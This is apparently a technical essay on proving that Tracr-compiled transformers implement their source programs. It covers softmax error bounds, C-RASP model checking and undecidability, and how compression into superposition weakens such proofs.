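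**Moving head.** The proof assumes that each count from 0 to n − 1 belongs to exactly one token and that code entries are correct to within 0.001. Under these assumptions, position i receives the token whose count is i. An error of 0.001 in a code changes a score by 0.1. In the worst case the right token scores 99.9, BOS 50.1 and every other token 0.1, so less than 10⁻²¹ of the attention weight goes to the wrong tokens.

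*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) gives an algorithm for this kind of worst-case reasoning. When each score can vary independently within a known range, it computes the exact worst case of the weighted average, and it remains practical for 512 scores. In tests on attention models where a standard method left most inputs uncertified, the exact calculation certified the majority of them. The calculation is exact only for this step, not for a whole transformer. A compiled head hardly needs this algorithm, because its scores are so far apart that a crude bound is already tight.

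The last step is to show that the counts satisfy the moving head's assumption. Among n distinct numbers, the smallest has count 0, the next has count 1, and so on up to n − 1, so each count occurs exactly once. Only this step uses the assumption that the tokens are distinct, and it doesn't involve the model's weights.

### Where errors accumulate

In `sort_unique`, the decoding MLP discards the error of the counting head, and the moving head nearly discards the error of the MLP. Programs that pass numbers from layer to layer without rounding them to categories have no such protection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a bound for this case. If ε is the error in the input to a layer with weights W and bias b, and h is the exact input, then the error in its output is at most

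|W| ε + γ (|W| (|h| + ε) + |b|)

where γ is roughly the number of terms in the sum times 6 × 10⁻⁸. The first part is the old error, scaled by the weights, and the second is new rounding. A layer with weights of size 1 passes the old error on in full, so ten such layers add up ten errors. If each layer doubles the old error, ten layers produce 1,023 times the error of one.

This matters even when the errors are tiny, as in the bracket checker. It subtracts one fraction from another, and the result can be off by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. When three brackets have opened and three have closed, the true difference is 0, but the computed one could be −10⁻⁷. A direct test for "smaller than 0" would then report an unmatched closing bracket. For ten tokens, the true negative difference closest to 0 is −0.1, so an MLP with its border at −0.05 gives the right answer.

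The networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified include one that reads Roman numerals and one that computes income tax. The first must pick a whole number, and its margin is 57 times the error bound, so they could prove it exact for every numeral from 1 to 3,999. The second outputs a continuous amount, and the certificate guarantees the result only to within $1.90.

### The cost compared with running every input

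For `sort_unique` with ten numbers and ten positions, the verifier checks the following table entries:

| Module | What to check | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Counting head | the score for each pair of numbers | 100 |
| Decoding MLP | the output for each count from 0 to 9 | 10 |
| Moving head | the score for each pair of count and position | 100 |
| Total | | 210 |

There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to order the ten numbers, or 9,864,100 inputs including shorter sequences. The same 210 entries cover all of them. The frame condition adds one pass over the weights.

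At this size, exhaustive testing is still reasonable, since a computer can run a few million short sequences quickly, without any argument about softmax. It becomes impractical with a larger vocabulary. For sequences of ten distinct numbers from 1 to 100, the tables grow to 10,110 entries, while the number of inputs grows to about 6 × 10¹⁹.

Other kinds of structure can also make a proof fast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues covered all 10¹⁶ inputs of their card-number network in a tenth of a second by tracking the 145 states that its running sums can reach. For a network that checks completed Sudoku grids, they compared the weights with a template and added a counting argument, which covered all 9⁸¹ grids in less than a second.

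### Correct weights for a wrong program

The proof about `sort_unique` has two parts, and either can fail without the other. The tables and error bounds show that the weights implement the program, and the argument about distinct numbers shows that the program sorts.

The sorting program printed in Lindner and colleagues' paper appears to contain an error of the second kind. It selects tokens that are "smaller or equal", although the text describes counting the smaller ones. The version in Tracr's program library, published by DeepMind (2022), uses a strict "smaller than". With "smaller or equal", each token also counts itself, so every count is one too high:

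| Token | Count with "smaller" | Count with "smaller or equal" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

The strict version gives 10, 20, 30. In the second version, nothing has a count of 0, so position 0 reads BOS, 10 and 20 move one place to the right, and 30 is left out of the output. A compiler would translate the second version faithfully, and every contract derived from it would hold. Only a separate specification, such as "the output contains the same numbers in increasing order", would reveal the mistake.

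Tracr's published code has a gap of the first kind. To list the values that an average of zeros and ones can take, it divides 0 and 1 by each possible length. For up to three tokens this gives 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, but not 2/3, the fraction after "x x a". This does no harm in `frac_prevs`, because no later block reads the result. But if we added a line to the program that marks every position where the fraction is above 0.6, Tracr would build an MLP with one bucket for each listed value. If the border between the buckets for 1/2 and 1 were halfway, at 3/4, then 2/3 would fall into the bucket for 1/2, and the model would fail to mark that position.

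A modular proof catches this before anyone runs the model. The head guarantees some fraction m/k, while the MLP assumes one of the four listed values. The fraction 2/3 is possible but not on the list, so the guarantee does not imply the assumption, and the proof fails at this step.

### One proof for the compiler or one for each model

*TorchProbe* (2023) describes two ways of showing that compiled code matches its source. A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, comes with a proof that covers every program it translates. Translation validation instead checks, for each program, that the output is equivalent to the source. Verified compilers need experts in theorem proving and a lot of manual work, and their proofs need updating whenever the language or the compiler changes.

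A single correctness proof for Tracr would have to cover every program it accepts, every vocabulary and every maximum length. It would also need conditions that the compiler does not currently enforce, such as a ramp slope that grows with the length. Tracr's documentation warns that some unsupported features can cause silent errors. Checking each model separately avoids these difficulties, because a compiler fault then matters only if it affects the model being checked. However, every new model needs its own check.

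A compromise suits Tracr because Tracr builds every model from a small library of blocks. Someone could prove one theorem for each type of block, for example that any head with these scores computes the average to within a given error. A checker would then confirm that a model's weights fit the templates and that the numbers meet each theorem's conditions. The template check for the Sudoku network already works this way.

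The checker must then be trusted. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, a 2026 paper about a different kind of compiler, proves its main theorem and the correctness of a reference checker in 5,909 lines of Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a proof. The checker it uses in practice is a separate Python program, and only testing and careful construction support the claim that it matches the proved one. The match between the formal model and the real machine also rests on tests.

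Coding agents are reducing the work needed for full proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a proof of one compiler pass in Rocq, another proof assistant, which took about 7,800 lines and 96 hours with an agent. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel agents helped move a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. Tracr is far smaller than a C compiler, but a proof of it would have to handle softmax and rounding, which C compilers largely leave to the hardware.

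### Machine-checked proofs so far

There seems to be no published machine-checked proof of Tracr or of any model it has compiled. The closest work is on transformers built by hand. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives explicit weight matrices that make a transformer simulate logic circuits, and verifies the construction in Lean. Attention looks up values and the MLP layers act as gates. According to IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, researchers also invented a language called Cybertron to prove that transformers can analyse the types in a computer program. They write the proof as code, and a computer checks it.

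Other projects address related parts of the problem. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) applies solvers to C-RASP programs but not to weights. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts blocks from trained transformers and attaches certificates that a small program can check.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) may be the most useful example to follow for checking each compiled transformer. It verifies short programs for graphics processors. A small, deterministic translator turns each program into Lean, where a solver handles the easy proofs and an AI agent attempts the rest. All the proofs use 32-bit numbers, because proofs over real numbers can hide differences that change a program's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same point about neural networks, citing work in which researchers fooled verifiers that ignored rounding.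 For `frac_prevs`, a proof over real numbers would give an error bound of 2 × 10⁻²², which is more than a thousand trillion times too small.

### Whether the proof is circular

One can object that such proofs are circular, because the compiler supplies the modules, their boundaries and the meaning of every dimension, and the contracts merely restate the program. On this view, a successful proof shows only that the compiler did what its makers intended.

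The objection is partly right. The proof of `sort_unique` started from the knowledge that the first head counts, and it wouldn't help anyone find a counting head in a trained model. So the method's success on compiled models is no evidence that it can handle the hardest part of verifying a trained model, which is finding a workable way to divide it into parts.

The proof can fail, so it is not circular. The verifier takes the contracts from the program and tests them against the weights. A ramp that is too shallow, a code left behind at BOS or a missing 2/3 would each make the proof fail, even with correct boundaries given in advance. The specification is also independent of the compiler, which has no rule that the output of `sort_unique` must be in order.

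Rotating the residual stream tests how much a method relies on the given boundaries. Rotation mixes all the dimensions without changing what the model computes. Lindner and colleagues suggest it because they warn that tools may exploit the way Tracr lines up each variable with its own dimension. A verifier who knows the rotation can undo it, and the proof is nearly unchanged, except that the zeros in the frame condition become rounding errors of around 10⁻⁷, which the proof must add to its bounds. A verifier who doesn't know the rotation has to find the variables first, and the compiler's records then show whether they are correct.

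These records also identify the intended circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out that current proof methods certify the behaviour of a model or of a circuit within it, but do not identify one true circuit. The verifier of a compiled model can take the intended circuit from the program and prove that the weights implement it.

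## Proofs about the program: model checking

The proof of `sort_unique` needed a separate argument, devised by a person, that the program sorts. For programs written in C-RASP, software can often find such an argument automatically, and the result holds for inputs of every length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. It checks only the program, so the weights still need a separate proof.

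### C-RASP

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, designed C-RASP so that every program compiles into a standard softmax transformer, with no limit on input length. To get this guarantee, they gave up RASP's general selectors and elementwise functions. A C-RASP program reads other positions mainly by counting them with #(P), the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where condition P holds.

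A program is a list of rules, and each rule has a value at every position. Counting rules have whole-number values built from constants, counts, sums, differences, minima, maxima and if-then-else. Boolean rules are true or false. They test which token is at the position, compare two counting rules, or combine other Boolean rules. The program accepts a word if the last rule is true at the last position. The version that Jiang and colleagues verify also allows counts over a window of recent positions and tests such as "this position is even".

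Four rules recognise balanced brackets:

```
open  := #("[")
close := #("]")
V     := open < close
D     := (#(V) = 0) and (open = close)
```

V marks a violation, a position by which more brackets have closed than opened. On the word [ ] ] [ the rules give:

| Position | Token | `open` | `close` | V | #(V) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [ | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| 2 | ] | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | true |
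| 3 | ] | 1 | 2 | true | 1 | false |
| 4 | [ | 2 | 2 | false | 1 | false |

The word has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the violation at position 3 stays in the count. The RASP bracket checker compared fractions, while this program compares counts. The two tests agree because both fractions have the same denominator.

### From counts to running sums

Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for programming embedded systems. A Lustre variable is an endless stream of values, one for each time step, and each position of the word becomes one step. Most rules carry over almost unchanged. A count such as #(V) becomes a running sum:

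```
N = if V then 1 else 0;
C = N -> pre(C) + N;
```

`pre(C)` is the value of C one step earlier, and the arrow gives the value for the first step, which has no earlier step. C grows by one at each step where V is true.

The translation represents each finite word as an infinite stream. It gives a number to each token and to two extra symbols, one that marks the end of the word and one that fills the rest of the stream. Another variable records whether the stream so far has this form.

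To compare two programs, the verifier puts both into one Lustre program with a shared input and adds a check, a condition that must hold at every step. If the question is whether the second program accepts every word that the first accepts, the check requires that, whenever a well-formed stream reaches its end marker, the second program accepts if the first does. For equivalence, the check requires both to give the same answer at that point. Kind 2, a model checker that uses general-purpose logic solvers, tries to prove that the check holds for all streams. If it instead finds a stream that violates the check, translating the stream's numbers back into tokens gives a counterexample word.

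A proof for every length works by induction. A small example is a second program that accepts any word that does not begin with a closing bracket. Its rule F is true only if the position is the first and the token there is "]", and the program accepts if #(F) = 0. It should accept every balanced word.

A solver cannot show that if this claim holds at one step, it holds at the next. One counterexample is a state with two opening brackets, one closing bracket, #(V) = 0 and #(F) = 1. The brackets program does not accept here, so the claim holds. After one more closing bracket, it accepts but the second program rejects. No real word leads to this state, but the claim alone does not exclude it. The stronger statement that #(V) is always at least #(F) does exclude it.

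1. At the first position, if the token is "]", then one bracket has closed and none has opened, so both V and F are true and both counts are 1. Otherwise #(F) is 0.
2. At every later position F is false, so #(F) stays the same, while #(V) never decreases.

If the brackets program accepts, #(V) is 0, so #(F) is also 0. Finding a stronger statement of this kind, called an invariant, is usually the hard part of such a proof. If the verifier had to show the converse, that every word passing the test is balanced, a single opening bracket would be a counterexample.

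### Searching for programs

Jiang and colleagues also wrote a search that finds a C-RASP program from words labelled "accept" or "reject". It fixes the number of rules and the largest constant, then repeatedly changes one rule at random. The search tries to lower a score that adds 1,000 for each misclassified word, 200 for each unused rule and 100 for each unit of program size. It uses simulated annealing, which can accept a worse program to escape a local minimum. At the published settings, the chance of accepting even the smallest increase in score is below 10⁻⁴³, so in practice the search moves only to programs whose score is the same or lower.

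To shrink a given program, the search proposes a candidate that fits the examples, and the Kind 2 verifier checks whether it is equivalent to the original. If it is not, the search adds the counterexample to the examples and tries again. A candidate that passes matches the original on all inputs, but is not proven to be the smallest possible. A second application, constraint learning, looks for a program that fits labelled examples and accepts only words that a given program accepts.

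Jiang and colleagues tested 18 languages with a limit of 300 seconds. Shrinking succeeded for 15 of them, including the first five in this table:

| Language | Rounds | Search (s) | Verification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| an even number of a's and nothing else | 4 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| a's followed by b's | 11 | 7.7 | 46.8 |
| balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 |
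| D2: balanced brackets at most 2 deep | 27 | 63.9 | 90.8 |
| D3: balanced brackets at most 3 deep | 12 | none | none |
| D12: balanced brackets at most 12 deep | 22 | none | none |
| PT-12: twelve letters in a given order, with gaps allowed | 20 | none | none |

For balanced brackets, each equivalence check took about two seconds on average. Constraint learning was harder and succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

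The three failures may be due more to the search than to the proofs. A program for D3 can be the same as one for D2 with a 3 in place of a 2, so it should not be much harder for a solver to check. Without the loop, the search reached only 99% accuracy on the training words for D3. For each failed language, the results record only that no fully accurate program was found in time.

The results also show why the loop needs proofs. A search using only examples found a program for D2 that classified all 200 held-out words correctly but got 2 of the 800 training words wrong, so testing it only on the held-out words would have missed the errors.

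The program used in an equivalence proof can itself be wrong, as the sorting program printed in Lindner and colleagues' paper appears to be. Jiang and colleagues print a benchmark program for "at least as many a's as b's" that tests the opposite, and one for "at least one a" that checks for a b. Both accept the one-letter word b, which both descriptions exclude. These may be printing errors, but a transformer proved equivalent to either printed program would recognize the wrong language.

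### Why no verifier can always answer

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts any word. Equivalence and inclusion are also undecidable, because a program accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that always rejects.

The proof turns equations into programs. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether an equation in whole numbers, such as x² + 3 = yz, has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich later completed the proof that no such method exists. Any such equation breaks down into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. C-RASP can handle the first two by counting letters. Multiplication needs a trick, since the language can add counts but not multiply them. Yang, Bergsträßer and their co-authors write 2 · 3 = 6 as a word like this one:

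xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

There are two x's, three y's and six z's. The program checks that the blocks are in the right order. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Each block therefore contains exactly as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. A longer word joins the pieces for all the steps, and the program checks that each variable has the same count in every piece. It accepts some word exactly when the equation has a solution, so deciding whether it accepts anything would answer Hilbert's question. Programs with counts nested two deep, like the one for balanced brackets, are enough for this.

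If two C-RASP programs differ, running both on every word, shortest first, will in principle eventually find a counterexample. If they agree, the search never ends. No algorithm can compute a length at which it could safely stop, because that would make equivalence decidable, which it is not. Testing up to some length therefore cannot replace induction for C-RASP in general.

Because the problem is undecidable, a tool like Kind 2 will time out on some questions however long it is allowed to run, and a timeout is not evidence for either answer. The proofs and counterexamples it does return are as reliable as they would be for a decidable problem. It can often succeed because ordinary programs compare a few counts in simple ways, while the undecidable cases come from programs that encode arbitrary equations.

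Restricting the language makes the problem decidable. In the positive fragment of C-RASP, a program may add counts and compare the total with a constant, but may not subtract one count from another. Yang, Bergsträßer and their co-authors show that if such a program accepts anything, it accepts a word of length at most exponential in the program's size. In theory, a checker can then try all words up to that length. The bound cannot be much smaller, since the short condition "exactly 1,000,000 a's" accepts only words of at least a million letters. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a polynomial bound on the word's length in compressed form, where a repeated block appears once with an exponent.

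*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether some program in the full C-RASP language recognises a given regular language (one that a finite state machine can recognise). If a specification is a state machine, a verifier can therefore find out in advance whether an equivalent C-RASP program exists.

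### From the program to the weights

Jiang and colleagues describe C-RASP as a surrogate for transformers that is easier to analyse. They learn their programs from examples rather than from a network, because the known translations from networks to programs cover only idealised transformers. Carrying a proof about a program over to actual weights requires a translation that is itself proved correct.

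Yang and Chiang gave the first translation from programs to weights. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that, for transformers without position codes, programs with counts nested k deep correspond exactly to networks with k layers, in both directions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) adds positional information to the language and translates it into idealised "limit transformers" to predict which tasks trained models can handle on longer inputs.

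| Translation | Direction | Main idealisation | What turns a comparison into a clear yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Chiang | program to network | exact real numbers | layer normalisation |
| *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* | both | no rounding of the sums inside attention | rounding |
| *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* | program to network | limit transformers | a step function |

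*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* points out that for each operation in the last column, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output. A network's numerical errors can do the most damage at inputs where this happens.

In Yang and Chiang's construction, an attention head gives equal weight to BOS and all tokens so far, so at the i-th token it computes a count divided by i + 1. The head in `frac_prevs` gives equal weight to the tokens alone. To compare two counts, the MLP produces +0.5/(i + 1) for "true" and −0.5/(i + 1) for "false", which are about ±0.0005 at the thousandth token. The MLP gives every other value in the vector the same magnitude, and layer normalisation then scales them all to ±1.

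The scaling also multiplies errors, here by about 2,000. Suppose each comparison carries an error of 10⁻⁶, which adding a thousand single-precision numbers can easily produce. At the thousandth token, the resulting ±1 is then off by about 0.002. In the worst case, the next count over all these values is off by about 0.0005 after the division, as large as the margin for the next comparison. An extra MLP layer that resets values near ±1 to exactly ±1, as Loom does for its binary digits, would stop the errors from growing.

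No such repair works at every length. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so beyond about 17 million tokens, two counts that differ by one can be stored as the same fraction. If a network also rounds its attention weights to a fixed number of decimal or binary places, the weights become 0 when the input is long enough. With ten binary places and rounding down, for example, a weight of 1/n becomes 0 once n exceeds 1,024.

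*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* avoids this by leaving the sums inside attention unrounded. Yang, Bergsträßer and their co-authors show that networks that round these sums too can express exactly the positive fragment. These networks can count only up to a threshold, so none of them recognises balanced brackets at every length. The proof about the brackets program holds for all lengths, but it can carry over to such a network only up to some maximum length.

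Translating a network into a program has a different problem, the size of the program. In the translation for networks that round everywhere, the program for a single MLP layer can grow in proportion to 2^(pd), where p is the number of bits per value and d is the number of dimensions. For 16-bit numbers and 14 dimensions, as in the compiled `frac_prevs`, 2^(pd) is about 3 × 10⁶⁷. Whether a translation of manageable size exists is an open question.

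The direction from program to network is more practical for a compiled model. To transfer a proof by Kind 2 to its weights, a verifier would need:

- a maximum length N and a number format
- for each counting head, a bound on the error of the stored fraction
- for each comparison, a proof that the errors of its inputs add up to less than 0.5/(N + 1)
- a contract for layer normalisation, which Tracr models do not have
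- a guarantee that true and false values return close enough to ±1 before the next count uses them

Together these would show that the network and the program give the same answer on every input of up to N tokens, so anything Kind 2 has proved about the program would also hold for the network up to that length. There seems to be no published proof that joins the two parts for an actual set of weights.

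## Compressing compiled models into superposition

A proof about a Tracr model relies on each variable having its own dimensions. To make compiled models smaller and more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed two of them into fewer dimensions, so that variables had to share dimensions. They then checked whether the models still computed their results in the same way.

### Tracr's compression experiment

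The compression uses a single matrix W, shared by every layer, with one row for each of the D original dimensions and one column for each of the d new ones. Row w_i is the direction in the smaller space that stores original dimension i. The model multiplies by W when a layer writes to the residual stream and by the transpose of W when a layer reads from it. Gradient descent adjusts only W, and all other weights stay as the compiler set them.

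If the original dimensions hold the values x_1 to x_D, a layer that reads dimension i from the compressed model gets

Σ_j (w_i · w_j) x_j

In the uncompressed model, the dot product w_i · w_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the layer gets exactly x_i. In the compressed model, it also gets a multiple of every other variable whose direction is not orthogonal to w_i.

The training loss has two equally weighted terms. One is the error of the final output. The other is the sum of squared differences between each layer's output in the compressed model and in the original, which pushes the compressed model to keep the original computation as well as the right answers. Each run took 300,000 steps and one to four hours on two processor cores.

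For `frac_prevs`, W reduced the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss in performance. Below 6, the model got worse. Lindner and colleagues looked at the dot products between the directions in a version with 8 dimensions:

- `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which the task needs, mostly had dimensions to themselves.
- The codes for a, b and c, which the task does not need, were gone.
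- The position codes overlapped. Only one of them is active at a time, so they rarely disturb each other.
- `is_x` and `tokens:x` shared part of their space.

Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not make this selection because it keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the code for "a" can vary as much as the code for "x".

The overlap between `is_x` and `tokens:x` need not cause an error. Suppose `is_x` has a direction of squared length 0.8, and its dot product with the direction of `tokens:x` is 0.2. After MLP 1 has run, both variables are 1 at an "x" and 0 everywhere else. The attention head therefore reads 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 at an "x" and 0 elsewhere, which is correct. A bound that treated the two variables as unrelated would count the 0.2 as an error. A tight contract for the compressed head has to include the fact that the two variables are always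 equal when the head runs.

### A changed code in `sort_unique`

The compressed `sort_unique` model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers produced different outputs from those of the compiled model. Lindner and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the outputs of corresponding layers stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. They traced the difference to `target_pos`, the count that gives each token's position in the sorted order. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot code, but the compressed model seems to store it as a number in a single dimension.

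Compression breaks two of the contracts in the proof of `sort_unique`. The decoding MLP no longer writes a one-hot code, so its guarantee is false, and so is the moving head's assumption that it reads one. The specification that the output is sorted can still hold, because it constrains only inputs and outputs. The failed proof shows only that the model does not work as the program describes. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the compiler's notes are no longer exact ground truth.

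A verifier could write new contracts, but would first have to find out how the moving head now works. The head must use at least two quantities that depend on the count. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying what it reads at one with what it reads at the other. If it read only one number that depends on the count, the highest score would always go to the largest or the smallest count. With three tokens, no position could select the one with the middle count.

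If the head could read both the count p and its square, for example, it could give position i the score 100 · (ip − p²/2). Leaving BOS aside, position 1 would then score the tokens as follows:

| Count p | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at position 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | −150 |

The right token's score is always 50 higher than its neighbours' scores. The new contract for the MLP would be "writes p to within e and p² exactly". An error of e in p changes a score at position i by 100 · i · e, so at position 9 errors in the scores of the right token and a neighbour can together cancel the lead when e reaches 1/36, or about 0.03. With the one-hot code, the head selects the right token as long as every entry is correct to within 0.25. A numerical code can therefore give the same answers with a much smaller margin for error, and accuracy tests would not reveal the difference.

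### What an overlap does to a contract

Overlaps also weaken contracts when the code stays the same. Suppose all directions have length 1 and any two of them have a dot product of at most 0.2 in size. If k other variables are active, each with the value 1, a reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 · k. In the moving head of `sort_unique`, an inverse temperature of 100 turns this into an error of 20 · k in the score. If the queries are exact, the scores have these limits:

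| Other active variables (k) | Right token, at least | Wrong token, at most | BOS, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 110 |

With one other active variable, the right token still leads BOS by 10, so BOS gets less than 0.00005 of the right token's weight. With two, the head may read BOS instead, and with three it may also pick the wrong token. Raising the inverse temperature doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors by the same factor as the scores. It only shifts more weight to whichever token already leads, even if that token is the wrong one.

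At every token in `sort_unique`, at least three other variables are active when the moving head runs: the token's own code, its position code and the constant `one`. The overlaps with the count would have to stay below about 0.08 to guarantee the right choice.

Heads that average are much more sensitive. The head in `frac_prevs` needs equal scores at all selected positions. If a stray variable adds 0.2 to the reading at one of them, that position's score rises by 20, its weight grows by a factor of about 500 million, and the head returns that position's value instead of the average. To get the exact fraction for ten tokens after rounding, the readings can differ by at most about 0.0002.

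The compressed `frac_prevs` model works anyway, so its overlaps must affect all selected positions almost equally. A variable like `one`, which has the same value everywhere, adds the same amount to every score, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Training can produce overlaps whose effects cancel, but a bound based only on the size of the overlaps does not account for this.

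A verifier who knows W can avoid crude bounds by computing every combination of variables that can occur at a position. For `sort_unique` with ten numbers and ten positions, the tables grow, because a score in the compressed model can depend on everything stored at both positions:

| Module | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting head | 100 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |
| Decoding MLP | 10 | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 |
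| Moving head | 100 | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 |

The tables have about a million entries, compared with 9.9 million possible inputs, so the modular proof loses most of its advantage at this size. With 100 numbers and sequences of ten, the tables grow to about 10⁸ entries for about 6 × 10¹⁹ inputs, so the modular proof takes far less computation. The modular proof would also need a bound on the small errors that each head passes on.

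### Circuits built to share space

Instead of compressing a finished model, one can design a network to compute in superposition and prove how large its errors are. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, did this for logic circuits, whose variables are all 0 or 1. They call a variable f ε-linearly represented if there is a fixed vector r such that, for every input x with activations a(x),

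|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

This has the form of a contract.

They contrast this with a weaker definition, which only requires that some threshold on r · a(x) separates the inputs with f = 1 from those with f = 0, however narrowly. They argue that an MLP layer may be unable to make "both are true" separable for two variables of this kind. Their example, which uses points (x, y) in a square and the variables "x > 0" and "y > 0", doesn't seem to prove this, because three ReLU units can compute the smaller of x and y, which is positive exactly when both are. The weaker definition is still unsuitable for a contract, since even a tiny error can change the answer near the threshold.

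Their central example is the universal AND, which takes m variables, of which at most s are active, and computes the AND of every pair. The obvious method uses one unit per pair, as Tracr's lookup tables do. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random subset of the variables. A unit connected to A, B and C computes

max(0, A + B + C − 1)

To read "A and B", they average all the units connected to both. Suppose ten units are connected to both A and B, and one of these is also connected to C:

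| Active variables | Output of the nine units without C | Output of the unit with C | Average | Correct value of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

With more units, the share that is also connected to another active variable shrinks, and so does the error. For a fixed s, the required number of units grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the inputs are in superposition, the required number grows roughly as √m.

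These results are asymptotic, so they describe growth for very large m. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the logarithmic factor alone is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million variables. With ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² units, whereas the obvious method needs only 5 × 10¹¹.

Hänni and colleagues also show that a wide enough MLP with random weights represents the universal AND. Someone could therefore read "A and B" from a network that never uses it. A successful readout supports a guarantee about one module but does not show that any later module uses the value.

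Deeper circuits need a way to stop errors from growing. Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with an error-correcting layer that returns the same variables with smaller errors. The decoding MLP in `sort_unique` has the same effect. With these layers, a network of width about m^(2/3) · s² can run a circuit with m variables per layer, s of them active at a time. The saving shrinks quickly as s grows. With a million variables and ten active at a time, this width is again about a million, even without the logarithmic factors. The theorem also excludes a negligible fraction of inputs, so it is weaker than a contract.

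### Whole networks in superposition

In Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea from logic gates to small neural networks, packing many of them into one large network. Each neuron of a small network has many copies in the large one, and each neuron of the large network serves several small ones. Averaging the copies recovers the original value if only a few small networks are active at once. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit depends on how many weights the large network has, not how many neurons.

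*Circuits in Superposition* has carried a notice since August 2025 that some of its mathematics is wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) explains that errors in the first construction grow too much over several layers. It gives a corrected construction for T small networks of width d, z of them active, in a large network of width D. Each small neuron gets S copies, and any two small networks share at most one copy per neuron, which limits how much one can interfere with another.

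The corrected calculation follows an error through the layers:

1. In layer 1, active networks leak a little of their signal into the inactive ones that share neurons with them.
2. The weights of the inactive networks are still present in the large network, so in layer 2 they process this leaked signal.
3. Their outputs land on neurons that the active networks use and return to them as noise.

From layer 2 onwards, the typical error in an active network at layer l is about

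√((l − 1) · z · T · d² / D²)

up to a constant factor. Keeping the worst error small as well limits T to roughly D²/(z² · d²). By comparison, the number of variables that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) approaches the same question from the other side and proves lower bounds on the resources that any such computation needs.

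The construction assumes that small amounts of noise entering one layer of an inactive network do not reach the next. Inactive parts therefore need contracts too. In an ordinary Tracr model, an inactive layer has output weights of zero and needs only a quick check. In superposition, a proof must show that every inactive network suppresses the noise it receives from the active ones.

This also limits what we can learn from single-layer experiments. *Compressed Computation* (2025), for example, studies the universal AND in one layer with inputs that are not in superposition, so noise never returns through inactive circuits. The sequel reports a preliminary experiment in which small trained networks connected each circuit to only a few neurons when the inputs were noisy, but not when they were clean.

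### A test with hand-written weights

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the corrected construction by writing the weights by hand. Each small network rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in each of six layers, but only if a switch variable α is 1. Plain rotations had not met the noise assumption, because a small error in a rotation's input produces an error of the same size in its output.

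The switch has to stay at 0 or 1 through all the layers. A single unit that computes 2α − 1 would double any error at each layer, so an error of 0.01 would become 0.64 after six layers. The test uses two units instead:

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This is 0 for α up to 0.25 and 1 for α from 0.75, so it removes any error of up to 0.25. (The post prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would give −1 for an active circuit.)

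The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, and each small network, or circuit, had 4. If one circuit is active at a time, the formula gives a limit of 62,500 circuits. In practice, even about 500 were hard to fit without errors ruining the computation within a few layers. The main failure was that inactive circuits switched on by mistake.

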